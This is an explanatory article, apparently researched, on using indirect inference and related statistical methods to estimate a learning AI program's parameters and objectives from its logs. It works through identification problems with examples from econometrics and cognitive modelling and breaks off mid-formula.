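# Can indirect inference identify what an AI system is optimising?

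## What is indirect inference, and what could it estimate about an AI system?

Indirect inference is a statistical method for estimating a model's parameters when the model can be simulated but its likelihood can't be calculated. The analyst simulates data from the model at a trial parameter value, computes the same summary statistics on the simulated and real data, and adjusts the parameter until the two sets of statistics match as closely as possible. Economists developed the method in the early 1990s to fit models of business cycles and other economic time series. They have since used it and similar methods to study investors, bidders and sellers who learn from experience.

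Some AI systems do similar work. A program that sets prices or bids in auctions makes a choice, receives feedback and chooses again, and somebody usually keeps a log. A regulator or auditor who has the log but not the code may want to know what the program is optimising, or how quickly it responds to feedback. Indirect inference is a natural candidate because a simple learning program is easy to simulate. What it could estimate depends on how the method works and on what "optimising" means, since people use the word in several senses.

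### Why a model can be easy to simulate and have no usable likelihood

The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability that the model would produce the observed data if the parameter had that value. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the value that makes the data most probable. Bayesian estimation multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution, which records what the analyst believed before seeing the data. Both methods require calculating the likelihood, which cannot be done for many models.

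*Generalized Indirect Inference for Discrete Choice Models* (Bruins, Duffy and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the multinomial probit, which models a person choosing the alternative with the highest utility, where each utility has a random part. To simulate a choice, the analyst draws the utilities and finds the largest. Calculating the probability of a choice is much harder, because the analyst never sees the random parts and must integrate over every combination of them that would give the chosen alternative the highest utility. Each extra alternative adds a dimension to the integral, as does each extra period if the random parts persist over time.

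The same problem occurs across the sciences. In economics it comes largely from latent variables, which affect the data but aren't observed, and in biology it often comes from dynamics that are very sensitive to their starting conditions. Shalizi (2021), in *A Note on Simulation-Based Inference by Matching Random Features*, cites an epidemic model that has only three adjustable parameters but produces 630 numbers of data, in daily series for several cities over some months. Such models take little compute to run, but there is no workable formula for the probability of a particular dataset.

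The likelihood can be computed for some learning agents. If the log contains every choice that a simple learner made and every reward it received, the analyst can replay the log, work out the probability of each choice, and multiply these probabilities together. The analyst can then use maximum likelihood, which *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation* lists among the common tools for fitting reinforcement-learning models to behaviour, and doesn't need indirect inference. The likelihood becomes hard to compute when the log omits feedback that the agent saw, or when the agent's internal state changes at random. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent variable sequence identification for cognitive models with neural network estimators*, report that a broad class of cognitive models has an intractable likelihood. Sometimes simulation is slow too. *Parameter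 Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* fits a model of people searching a drop-down menu in which a reinforcement-learning program must first compute the best search strategy, so each new parameter value requires a new round of training. The likelihood would also be hard to compute from a log that contained only a deployed AI system's outputs, without the feedback that shaped them.

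### The estimator

The method uses two models. The structural model simulates how the agent chooses and learns, and the analyst wants to estimate its parameters, θ. The auxiliary model is a simple statistical description of the data, often a linear regression, that the analyst can fit quickly but knows is wrong about how the data arose. Its coefficients serve as the auxiliary statistics. The procedure below largely follows *The ABC of Simulation Estimation with Auxiliary Statistics* (Forneron and Ng, 2015).

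1. Compute the auxiliary statistics on the observed data. Call the result b̂.
2. Draw the random numbers for S simulations and keep them fixed from here on.
3. Choose a trial value of θ and use it to simulate S data sets, each the size of the real one.
4. Compute the same statistics on each simulated data set and take their average, b̄(θ).
5. Measure the distance between b̂ and b̄(θ), change θ, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the distance stops falling.

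In symbols, the estimate is

θ̂ = the θ that minimises [b̂ − b̄(θ)]′ W [b̂ − b̄(θ)].

With a single statistic, the distance is the squared gap between the real and simulated values. With several, the weighting matrix W determines how much each gap counts. The most efficient choice is the inverse of the statistics' variance matrix, which gives noisy statistics little weight and accounts for correlation between statistics. Because the random numbers are kept fixed, any change in the distance comes from the change in θ and not from new noise. Simulation still adds some error, multiplying the variance of the estimate by 1 + 1/S, so ten simulated data sets increase it by 10 per cent.

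Indirect inference is harder to carry out when choices are discrete, and most of what an AI system logs is discrete. A tiny change in θ either flips a simulated choice or changes nothing, so the distance moves in steps and gradient-based optimisers have no slope to follow. Bruins and colleagues replace each simulated choice with a smooth function of the underlying utilities, and reduce the smoothing as the sample grows. In their experiments, the estimates were nearly as precise as those from maximum likelihood, provided the auxiliary model was rich enough.

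Three papers developed the method between 1993 and 1996. Smith (1993), in *Estimating Nonlinear Time-Series Models Using Simulated Vector Autoregressions*, estimated a model of the US business cycle, using regressions of several economic series on their own past values as the auxiliary model. Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault (1993), in *Indirect Inference*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Applied Econometrics*, gave the general treatment. They start from an "incorrect" criterion, one that would give the wrong answer if the analyst optimised it directly, and use simulation to correct the error. They require only that the model can be simulated. Gallant and Tauchen (1996), in *Which Moments to Match?*, proposed a variant that saves computing time. They fit the auxiliary model once, to the real data, and then look for the θ at which the simulated data would leave that fit unchanged.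 They check this with the score, the slope of the auxiliary model's log-likelihood, which is zero at the best fit.

### When the estimate converges on the true value

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true parameter value as the data grow. If the structural model generated the data at some value θ₀, whether indirect inference is consistent depends mainly on two conditions.

As the samples simulated at θ grow longer, the statistics must converge to a fixed value b(θ), uniformly over the range of θ. The map from θ to b(θ) is the binding function.

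The binding function must also be one-to-one, so that no two values of θ give the same b(θ). If both conditions hold, the observed statistics approach b(θ₀) and the simulated ones approach b(θ), so in the limit the distance between them is zero only when θ = θ₀.

The auxiliary model doesn't have to be true. Drovandi (2018), in *ABC and Indirect Inference*, describes the method as a correction for assuming the wrong model. It finds the θ that could have produced the auxiliary estimate, even if that estimate would be misleading when taken at face value. A wrong structural model is a much more serious problem, which a later section covers.

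Analysts can usually make the convergence condition plausible, but the one-to-one condition is harder to check. It requires at least as many statistics as parameters, and even then a nonlinear system of equations can have several solutions. Gallant and Tauchen call analytic verification difficult and suggest watching the optimiser for flat spots, where θ changes and the distance does not. Their example, from their own work, is a stochastic volatility model, in which the variability of a price itself varies at random. Some of its parameters show up only in the third and fourth moments of the data, roughly its skewness and the thickness of its tails. A wrong setting left them with an auxiliary model that captured neither, and they learned of the mistake from the optimiser's behaviour. Work on learning agents often just assumes the condition. For example, *State-Observation Sampling and the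 Econometrics of Learning Models* (2011) lists a one-to-one binding function among its assumptions.

Better statistics fixed the problem in the volatility example, but no statistics can help if the parameter θ isn't identified. A parameter is identified if only one value of it could have produced the distribution of the data. Otherwise, at least two values imply exactly the same distribution, so every statistic behaves the same under each.

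### An example with two answers

Let a series follow

y(t) = e(t) + θe(t−1),

where the e(t) are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) shocks with mean zero and variance σ². Each observation is today's shock plus an echo of yesterday's, and θ is the strength of the echo. Statisticians call this a first-order moving average. Its likelihood is in fact computable, which makes it a convenient place to see what the method does.

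Take the first autocorrelation, the correlation between neighbouring observations, as the auxiliary statistic. The variance of y is (1 + θ²)σ² and the covariance of neighbours is θσ², so the binding function, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) derives it, is

b(θ) = θ/(1 + θ²).

In the long run, regressing y(t) on y(t−1) gives the same number as its coefficient. The statistic therefore comes from a deliberately wrong auxiliary model, in which today's value depends on yesterday's value instead of yesterday's shock. *Indirect Inference for Locally Stationary Models* (2019) pairs the same two models but lets θ drift over time.

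Suppose the analyst observes an autocorrelation of 0.4. Setting θ/(1 + θ²) equal to 0.4 gives 0.4θ² − θ + 0.4 = 0, which has the solutions (1 ± 0.6)/0.8, or θ = 0.5 and θ = 2. Both values fit perfectly. An optimiser that moves downhill from θ = 0 will stop at 0.5, and one that starts from θ = 3 will stop at 2. Neither run will show a flat spot or any other sign of a problem, but the two answers describe different mechanisms. The echo is half as strong as the original shock if θ = 0.5 and twice as strong if θ = 2.

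Adding the variance of the series as a second statistic does not help. With θ = 0.5 and σ² = 4, the variance of y is 5 and the covariance of neighbours is 2. With θ = 2 and σ² = 1, they are again 5 and 2. Because the variance and covariances fully describe a Gaussian series with mean zero, both cases imply the same distribution for the whole record, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Améndola and Riffo (2026) describe the general case in *Likelihood Geometry of Moving Average and Autoregressive Processes*. A moving average with q echoes corresponds to a polynomial with q roots, and replacing any root by its reciprocal leaves the covariances unchanged, so models with more echoes have more parameter values that fit equally well.

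The usual remedy is to rule out one of the answers beforehand. *Mean likelihood estimators* (2016), for instance, restricts θ to lie between −1 and 1 "for identifiability", which leaves 0.5 as the only solution. The analyst imposes this restriction, and nothing in the series supports it. The estimate of 0.5 therefore reflects a convention rather than knowledge about the process, unless there is an outside reason to think that an echo cannot be louder than the original.

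Even a unique estimate can be inaccurate. The binding function peaks at 0.5, where θ = 1, and is nearly flat close to the peak. If the true θ is 0.5 and the measured autocorrelation is 0.01 too low, the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.48. If the true θ is 0.9, the same error lowers the estimate to about 0.80.

An analyst with no grounds for the restriction can instead report both values. This is partial identification, in which the data narrow the parameters to a set rather than a single value. Li and Henry (2026), in *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models*, extend the method to structural models that allow more than one prediction, such as a game with several possible equilibria in which firms decide whether to enter a market. For each candidate θ, they search the data distributions that θ allows for the one that best matches the auxiliary statistics,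 and they keep θ if a test cannot distinguish the remaining mismatch from zero. In a simulated game with 100 potential entrants and 5,000 observations, testing one candidate took one to three seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

### Simulated moments and approximate Bayesian computation

The method of simulated moments also matches simulated statistics to real ones, but it uses plain averages, such as means and variances, in place of the coefficients of an auxiliary model. Duffie and Singleton (1993), in *Simulated Moments Estimation of Markov Models of Asset Prices*, developed it for dynamic models of the kind used in finance. Drovandi treats it as a special case of indirect inference.

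Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) developed in population genetics. In its simplest form, the analyst draws a value of θ from the prior distribution, simulates a data set, and keeps the draw if its statistics fall within some tolerance of the observed ones. The kept draws approximate the posterior distribution, the range of values that remain credible after seeing the data. The tolerance can never be zero in practice, whereas indirect inference with as many statistics as parameters can reduce its distance to machine precision. But ABC has an advantage in the moving-average example. If the prior covers both solutions, the kept draws would cluster around 0.5 and 2 and show the ambiguity, which would be hidden if the prior excluded the second solution by allowing only values below 1.

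More recent methods train a neural network on simulated data to estimate the parameters directly from a data set. *The Simulacrum* (2026) contrasts this with indirect inference, which has to solve a new optimisation problem for each data set. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) favours simulated moments where a few moments identify the parameters well, indirect inference where the analyst has an informative auxiliary model, and the neural methods where a single computationally demanding training run will be used for many later estimates. The choice affects computation and precision but not identification, since a network trained on moving averages would also be unable to distinguish 0.5 from 2.

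### The parameters of a learning agent

For an AI system, the structural model would be a simulated learning agent, whose choice rule changes with the payoffs or feedback it receives. For example, a simple model of a program that picks one of ten prices for a product each day has four parts.

The reward function assigns a payoff to each action in each situation, or state. Here, the payoff might be the day's profit from charging a given price in a given season.

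The learning rate, α, is the weight that the agent gives to its newest feedback. The agent keeps an estimate Q of what each price is worth and, after receiving a payoff r, updates it by

new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q).

If the old estimate is 10 and the payoff is 20, an agent with α = 0.1 moves to 11 and one with α = 0.5 moves to 15.

The choice precision, β, sets how reliably the agent picks the option it values most. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the option's value to the agent. If two options differ in value by 1, an agent with β = 1 picks the higher-valued option 73 per cent of the time, and an agent with β = 5 picks it more than 99 per cent of the time. Many authors use the inverse of β and call it temperature.

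The discount factor, γ, is the weight an agent gives a payoff one step later relative to a payoff now. A payoff ten steps away gets 35 per cent of the weight of a payoff now at γ = 0.9, and 90 per cent at γ = 0.99. An agent that looks ahead replaces r in the update with r plus γ times the value of the best option in the next state.

The auxiliary statistics could then be how often the program charges each price, how often it changes price, and the coefficients of a regression of today's price on yesterday's price and sales. The analyst would simulate the learner at trial values of all four ingredients and look for values that produce matching statistics.

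Computer scientists call part of this task inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the observer sees a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, and tries to recover the reward function from which the agent computed it. The observer may or may not know the discount factor. This set-up doesn't include a learning rate, because the policy no longer changes. Estimating a learning rate requires a record of the agent while it is still learning.

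Engineers also use "learning rate" to mean the size of the steps by which a training algorithm changes a neural network's weights. Those steps do not appear directly in the logs of a system whose weights stay fixed after release. Such a system may still respond to feedback within a single task or conversation, and its behavioural learning rate would describe how strongly it responds.

### What "optimising" can mean

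Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train its pricing program in a simulated market, with weekly revenue as the reward, and then deploys it. Someone who asks what the program is optimising could mean any of four things.

One is the training reward, here weekly revenue. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, calls this the base objective, the criterion a training algorithm uses to select among possible models. It is in the developer's code. Deployment logs record how the trained system behaves, and they are evidence about the training reward only if the analyst also assumes something about how well the training worked.

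An economist is more likely to mean a payoff quantity, such as the seller's cost per unit. The economist assumes that the seller maximises profit and finds the cost that would make the observed price the most profitable one. If the seller can sell 100 − p units at price p, the most profitable price is halfway between 100 and the unit cost, so a price of 60 implies a cost of 20. The economist uses the log to estimate the cost, but assumes profit maximisation from the start. A program that maximised revenue would charge 50 whatever its costs, and the same calculation would give a cost of zero.

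The question may also concern the utility that best summarises the program's choices, meaning the values for outcomes that make its behaviour look most like maximisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls this the behavioural objective and defines it as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Of the four, this is the one that behavioural logs give direct evidence about. Indirect inference on a simulated learner would estimate it, provided that the learner is of the right kind and the program behaves in the log as it does elsewhere. The notion is weak, however. The same paper says that arguably any system has a behavioural objective, "including bricks and bottle caps", although an actual optimiser is more likely to have a meaningful one.

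Finally, the system may have a goal represented inside it. Training sometimes produces a model that searches through possible outputs or plans for the one that scores best on some objective, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls that objective the mesa-objective. Whether a system has one depends entirely on its internal workings. One pricing program might forecast the revenue from every price each morning and choose the price with the highest forecast, while another looks up the day's price in a table stored during training. Only the forecasting program has a goal in this sense, but the two will produce identical logs as long as the table is accurate for the conditions that arise.

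## Can it recover a learning agent's parameters when the model of the agent is right?

Indirect inference is in its most favourable setting when the analyst already knows what kind of learner produced the data and lacks only its parameter values. There is a detailed example of the method succeeding in this setting, although the learner was a simulated investor and not an AI system.

### An investor who learns about volatility

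In *State-Observation Sampling and the Econometrics of Learning Models*, the economists Laurent Calvet and Veronika Czellar model a stock market with one representative investor. The stock pays dividends whose volatility changes at random. The volatility depends on several hidden components. Each is either high or low, and some change often while others rarely do. Each day the investor observes the dividend, total consumption in the economy and a noisy reading of each component. She updates her beliefs about volatility by Bayes' rule and prices the stock accordingly. The analyst sees only the stock's daily return.

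The analyst wants to estimate four parameters. Three describe volatility: how far apart the high and low values are, how often the fastest component changes, and how widely the components differ in speed. The fourth is the noise in the investor's readings, which determines how she learns. A Bayesian gives little weight to a reading she knows is noisy, so high noise acts much like a low learning rate.

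The noise affects returns because the investor recognises bad news faster than good news. A large swing in dividends is very unlikely when volatility is low, so she can conclude from a single one that volatility has risen, and the price drops at once. Small swings can occur at any level of volatility, so she notices only gradually that volatility has fallen, and the price recovers slowly. With noisier readings she relies more on the dividends, and returns become more lopsided, with sharper falls than rises.

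The analyst can easily simulate this market by drawing a volatility state and the investor's signals, updating the investor's beliefs and computing the return. Calculating the probability of an observed return is much harder, because the signals affect the return both directly, through the dividend, and indirectly, through beliefs that the analyst can't see. The calculation would have to cover every combination of hidden states and beliefs that could have led to that return. Calvet and Czellar can approximate the likelihood by simulation, but they use ten million simulated points per day, so a single evaluation on about 20,000 days of data takes some 200 billion calculations. A typical optimiser needs about 500 such evaluations to estimate the parameters.

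The auxiliary model is the same market with a fully informed investor, who sees the volatility state directly. She has nothing to learn, so the return depends only on the dividend and on the current and previous states, and a standard formula gives the likelihood. The model is wrong in a known way. Its estimate of how widely the components differ in speed is biased, but indirect inference corrects the bias.

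A fully informed investor has no signal noise, so the auxiliary model supplies only three statistics for four parameters. The fourth statistic has to measure how lopsided returns are. Calvet and Czellar use the median return, which extreme days barely affect. A few such days can dominate the more obvious choice, the third moment (the average of the cubed returns). The median works because their model holds the mean return almost constant, so the median moves away from the mean as returns become more lopsided.

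They examined the binding function by simulating ten million days at each of many parameter values. Each auxiliary statistic moved steadily in one direction as its matching structural parameter changed. This is encouraging, but they varied only one parameter at a time, so two very different combinations of parameters could still produce the same statistics.

The main test used 100 artificial samples generated from known parameter values, each covering 20,000 days, or roughly eighty years of trading. Calvet and Czellar estimated the parameters of each sample by indirect inference with the median, by indirect inference with the third moment, and by simulated moments. The simulated moments method matched the second, third and fourth moments of returns and a measure of how returns predict later volatility. Both versions of indirect inference were more accurate and less biased than simulated moments,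 and the median gave much better estimates of the signal noise than the third moment did. All three estimators used the same simulated market, so the difference came from the choice of statistics.

They then applied the median version to daily returns on a broad index of US stocks from 1926 to 2009, estimating the parameters on the years up to 1999 and keeping the last ten years to test forecasts. The estimate of signal noise depended heavily on the number of volatility components:

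| Volatility components | Estimated signal noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8 | 61,617 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.17 |

With one component, the auxiliary statistics hardly changed when the noise level did, so they gave almost no information about it. The enormous standard error at least reveals this failure. The four-component version fitted best and also forecast well. Daily losses should exceed a correct 5 per cent threshold on 5 per cent of days. Between 2000 and 2009, they exceeded the model's threshold on 4.7 per cent of days and that of GARCH, a standard volatility model, on 15.4 per cent. Good forecasts suggest that the model describes returns well, but nobody knows how noisy real investors' signals were, so only the artificial samples show whether the method recovers the noise.

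Indirect inference recovered how the investor learned, but the study assumed her objective rather than estimating it. She maximises a standard utility function, and Calvet and Czellar chose her risk aversion so that the average stock price would equal 25 years of dividends. They also set the remaining parameters in advance, mostly from consumption data. Calvet and Czellar (2015) later generalised the approach in *Through the looking glass*. They simplify the agents' problem until the likelihood becomes tractable, then use the simplified economy as the auxiliary model.

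### Separating the learning rate from choice precision

A simpler learner shows which features of a log carry information about which parameter. Suppose a program chooses between two suppliers each day and afterwards finds out what it would have earned from each. Let d(t) be the payoff from the first supplier minus the payoff from the second on day t, and let D(t) be the same gap in the program's estimates. The program updates both estimates with learning rate α, so

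D(t+1) = (1 − α)D(t) + αd(t).

Under the usual choice formula with precision β, the log-odds of choosing the first supplier (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the second) are βD(t). Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

log-odds on day t+1 = βα[d(t) + (1 − α)d(t−1) + (1 − α)²d(t−2) + …],

plus a remnant of the program's starting estimates that fades with time. The payoff gap k days before the latest one therefore has a weight of βα(1 − α)^k. The table compares two programs.

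| Payoff gap | α = 0.1, β = 5 | α = 0.2, β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 day earlier | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 days earlier | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 6 days earlier | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Sum of all weights | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The latest payoff moves the two programs' log-odds by the same amount, because βα is 0.5 for both. An analyst who measured only that effect couldn't tell a slow learner that chooses consistently from a fast one that chooses erratically. The effects of earlier payoffs separate the two programs, because the weight on a payoff shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with each day further back. The analyst can therefore get α from the rate of decline and β from the sum of the weights. The absolute difference between the two columns is largest six days back, so a regression that stops at two or three days would miss much of the evidence.

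Neuroscientists already use suitable auxiliary models. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* uses a logistic regression to model each choice between two options from the points won and the choices made in the previous five trials. *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency* relates regressions of this type to a learner with the choice formula used here. Five trials would be too few to cover the memory of a program with α = 0.1, and leaving out older payoffs can distort the coefficients, but indirect inference also corrects for this distortion.

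If the log records the payoffs, telling the two programs apart doesn't take much data. Suppose the daily payoff gaps are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. By a rough calculation, a log of about 130 days would typically make the true parameter pair twenty times as likely as the other.

A log of choices alone is less informative. Suppose that payoff gaps persist, so that each day's gap is a fraction ρ of the previous day's gap plus a new shock. A shock then has a lasting effect because the market carries it forward at rate ρ and the program retains it at rate 1 − α. These two rates are interchangeable in the formula for the log-odds. For example, one program might have α = 0.1 and β = 5 in a market where ρ = 0.5, and another might have α = 0.5 and β = 1 in a market where ρ = 0.9. If the shocks are the same size in both markets, a shock of 1 raises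 either program's log-odds by 0.50 on the next day, 0.70 on the day after and about 0.76 on the third day, and the two responses remain equal from then on.

The programs' choices therefore have exactly the same distribution, although one program learns slowly in a fast-changing market and the other learns quickly in a slow-changing one. As with the moving average, no choice of statistics and no amount of data on their choices can tell the programs apart. A separate record of the market would, because it would reveal ρ.

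### Reward scale and choice precision

Doubling every payoff doubles D, and halving β then restores the original log-odds. The reward scale and the choice precision β therefore affect choices only through their product. A program that measures its profit in dollars with β = 5 behaves the same as one that measures it in cents with β = 0.05.

Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, make this point about models of human learning. Such models usually assume that a reward of 100 points is worth 100 to everyone. If people value points differently, the analyst can estimate either that valuation or β, but not both. Van Maanen and Miletić write that the data determine the ratio of the two, although their learning rule implies the product. The learning rate isn't affected, because changing the scale multiplies every weight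 in the table by the same number and doesn't change how fast the weights shrink.

Fixing a different parameter can change a comparison's conclusions. Van Maanen and Miletić simulated 20 people trying to detect a faint signal, who differed systematically in how much evidence they required before reporting one. The analysis recovered this pattern when the usual parameter was fixed, but when the signal's strength was fixed instead, people appeared to differ mainly in how noisy their perception was. An auditor who ranked pricing programs by estimated precision would have the same problem, because a program with a high estimate might choose more reliably or might just have larger rewards.

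Adding the same amount to both payoffs does not change the agent's choices, which is a small example of a wider ambiguity about the shape of the reward function.

At low precision, the other parameters also become hard to estimate. If β is zero, the program chooses at random and its learning rate has no effect on the log. *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data* (Ichimura and Bracht, 2001) shows this for a richer model, experience-weighted attraction, developed by the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho. A player in this model learns from the payoffs she received and from the payoffs her other options would have earned, which are weighted by δ. When δ is 0, she learns only from the payoffs she received, and when it is 1, she gives both kinds equal weight.

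Ichimura and Bracht study matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability. A player with zero sensitivity to payoffs does the same, and none of her other parameters can then be estimated, so competent play of this game leaves little evidence about how the players learned it. Even when sensitivity wasn't zero, they found a ridge in the likelihood, along which sensitivity and δ could vary with little change in fit as long as their product stayed constant. Estimating the product directly made the calculation more stable, but it couldn't recover δ when sensitivity was close to zero.

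### What remains after learning has converged

Suppose the first supplier always pays 1 more than the second. The program's estimated gap D approaches 1 whatever its learning rate, so the log-odds approach β. If D starts at zero, a program with α = 0.1 needs 44 days to close 99 per cent of the distance, and one with α = 0.2 needs 21 days. During those weeks the log contains information about α. Afterwards, two programs with the same β but different learning rates choose each supplier with practically the same probability.

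A log that starts after the program has settled can perhaps be used to estimate how precisely the program chooses, but not how fast it learned. A longer log helps to estimate the learning speed only if payoffs change and the program adjusts again, which it won't do if its learning rate has fallen to zero.

Macroeconomists have studied a related problem in models where expectations affect prices. In a simple version, today's price depends partly on what people expected it to be and partly on a constant. If people already know the average price, their expectation never changes, and the analyst can't separate its effect from that of the constant. If they are still learning, their expectation changes and the analyst can see how prices respond. Chevillon, Massmann and Mavroeidis (2010), in *Inference in models with adaptive learning*, warn that identification can still be weak in such models,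 which makes the usual tests unreliable.

In a 2008 working paper of the same title by Mavroeidis, Chevillon and Massmann, they calculate how much data the usual test needs before its textbook distribution becomes a good approximation. The answer depends on the learning rate and on how strongly expectations feed back into prices:

| Feedback from expectations | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.1 |
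|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.95 | 170,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.99 | 500,000 | 170,000 | 80,000 |

Each entry is a number of observations. Recovering the parameters is difficult partly because expectations drift slowly and partly because they hardly vary, and a low learning rate makes both problems worse. A macroeconomist with quarterly data gets 400 observations in a century. A program that makes thousands of decisions a day could supply half a million within months, but only if its behaviour kept varying.

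When identification is weak, information about the parameters can still accumulate, though slowly. People who average all past prices have a learning rate that falls towards zero, so their expectations settle and the analyst's two explanatory variables become nearly indistinguishable. Christopeit and Massmann (2017), in *Estimating Structural Parameters in Regression Models with Adaptive Learning*, prove that ordinary least squares still converges on the true values in this case, although its errors may not follow the usual distributions. *Estimation and inference in adaptive learning models with slowly decreasing gains* finds that when the learning rate falls slowly enough, the estimates have a normal distribution centred on the true parameters. In the supplier example, constant payoffs leave no variation at all once the program has adjusted, so information stops accumulating.

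### Recovering known parameters from simulated learners

Psychologists and economists routinely check their models with parameter recovery. They simulate an agent with known parameters, fit the same model to its choices and compare the estimates with the true values. Most of these studies use maximum likelihood, which under standard conditions is at least as precise in large samples as any other estimator. So if maximum likelihood can't recover a parameter from a complete log, indirect inference can't recover it from the same log either.

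Some studies have recovered a learning agent's parameters well. *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between true and estimated learning rates in a recovery check. The average error was 0.105 on a parameter that normally lies between 0 and 1, which is accurate enough to rank agents with very different learning rates, but not to distinguish 0.1 from 0.2. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), which models how travellers adapt their choices to experience, recovered all the parameters of a simple learning model very well. Recovery was weaker in a version that sorted travellers into hidden classes, particularly when the classes behaved alike.

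Learning also has to influence the agent's choices enough. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (2026) simulated agents whose choices combined learning from reward with a second influence. When reward learning had a low weight, estimates of the learning rate could be poor even with the right family of models and with the noise and reward scale known.

*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) shows when a learning agent's parameters can be recovered and when recovery fails. The simulated agent chooses between two buttons that pay off with probabilities s and 1 − s. It keeps an estimate of s, updates it with a fixed learning rate and always decides on the button that looks better. Noise then flips some of these decisions before the observer sees them. The study simulated 60 data sets of 300 choices for each of 81 combinations of learning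 rate and noise level.

The estimates of the noise were accurate throughout. The estimates of the learning rate were accurate only when the true rate was between about 0.1 and 0.3 and noise flipped fewer than 40 per cent of decisions. With more noise, they were biased. When the true rate was above 0.5, the average estimate was nearly the same whatever the true rate, and depended mostly on the amount of noise.

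The agent's decision rule explains the failure above 0.5. At those rates the latest outcome counts for more than all earlier ones together, so the agent's estimate favours whichever button that outcome favoured. Agents with learning rates of 0.6 and 0.9 therefore make identical decisions after the same outcomes. The likelihood is flat above 0.5, so an analyst can tell from the data that the rate is in that range but can't narrow it further. The rate is only partially identified even though the model is correctly specified and the log is complete, and reporting a single number would conceal this. An agent whose choices varied smoothly with its estimates, like the program with two suppliers, would not have this particular problem.

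The same study fitted the model to 60 people. For the 16 it described best, the estimated learning rates ranged from 0.10 to 0.67, with a small cluster at the high end. The low estimates may be informative, but the high ones show little more than that these people followed the latest outcome.

Ichimura and Bracht also found that fast learners' parameters are harder to estimate. They simulated a reinforcement learner playing matching pennies, with a memory parameter that sets how much of its old valuations it keeps each round. When the parameter is low, the learner forgets quickly, so each payoff affects its later choices only briefly. In one set of simulations with 500 rounds of play by a single pair, the estimates of this parameter had a standard deviation of 0.12 when the true value was 0.2 and 0.02 when it was 0.8.

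Longer play did little to improve estimates of the parameter that describes the players' initial preferences, because its influence fades after the first rounds. In the simulations with a memory of 0.2 and a true value of zero for this parameter, the average estimate was −74 after 50 rounds and still −8 after 500. Using more pairs of players improved the estimates greatly, because each pair added another set of first rounds. For the same reason, an auditor trying to learn a program's starting estimates would do better with short logs from many fresh copies than with one long log.

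Their comparison of five estimators bears on the choice of auxiliary statistics. Maximum likelihood, which predicts each choice from the player's own history, performed well, and a least-squares version was nearly as good. Two other estimators simulated the whole course of play and compared the average simulated player with the observed choices. For a single pair, their estimates of payoff sensitivity had standard deviations about three times as large as those from maximum likelihood. The fifth estimator first averaged choices over blocks of rounds, and its bias sometimes grew with the sample size. Averaging discards the connection between a payoff and the choice that follows it, which contains most of the information about learning. A regulator who matched only a program's monthly average prices would lose the same information.

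All these tests assume that the analyst knows the learning rule. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, asked whether an analyst could infer it from the data. He simulated players who followed known rules in simple games and applied four econometric methods to their choices. All four had difficulty identifying the right rule. In *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon summarises the result as a lack of power to reject incorrect models. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in the survey *Learning and Equilibrium*, cite this result as one reason for saying little about estimated learning rules.

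*Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models* (James and Reagle, 2013) investigates the cause by simulating bidders who follow the experience-weighted attraction model. One group bid in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Another used a procedure where a random draw sets the price and the bid determines only whether a trade takes place. The paper then compares how likely bidders with different parameters were to make each possible bid after 50 rounds.

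Very different parameters often led to nearly the same probabilities. Under most settings of the other parameters that James and Reagle examined, a bidder in the random-price procedure who ignored the payoffs of untried bids was statistically indistinguishable from one who gave them full weight. They also reran the simulation 999 times with the same parameters and new random draws, and for most parameter combinations in the random-price procedure, their test falsely detected a change in parameters in every run. The auctions had the same problem over a smaller range of parameters.

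These comparisons use only a snapshot of the bidders after the last round, so they understate what a full record can reveal. An analyst who knows every random price can remove the variation due to luck by giving the simulated bidder the same prices. With only the bids, the analyst must simulate the prices too, so differences caused by luck add noise to every auxiliary statistic. In the random-price procedure, these differences were often larger than those caused by the learning parameters.

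## Does behaviour determine the reward function?

The learners in the previous section had known payoffs, and the analyst wanted to find out how they responded to them. Finding out what an agent values is a different problem, and a longer log may not help with it. Suppose the agent has stopped learning and the log is long enough for the analyst to know its policy exactly, meaning the probability of every action in every state. Suppose also that the analyst knows the agent maximises expected discounted reward, apart from some randomness in its choices.

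Inverse reinforcement learning has a counterpart in economics called dynamic discrete choice, which economists have applied to decisions such as when a bus company replaces an engine. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both methods in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that their mathematics is nearly the same.

### Counting the unknowns

Under the usual choice formula, the log-odds of choosing action a over action a′ in state s are

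log[π(a|s)/π(a′|s)] = β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)],

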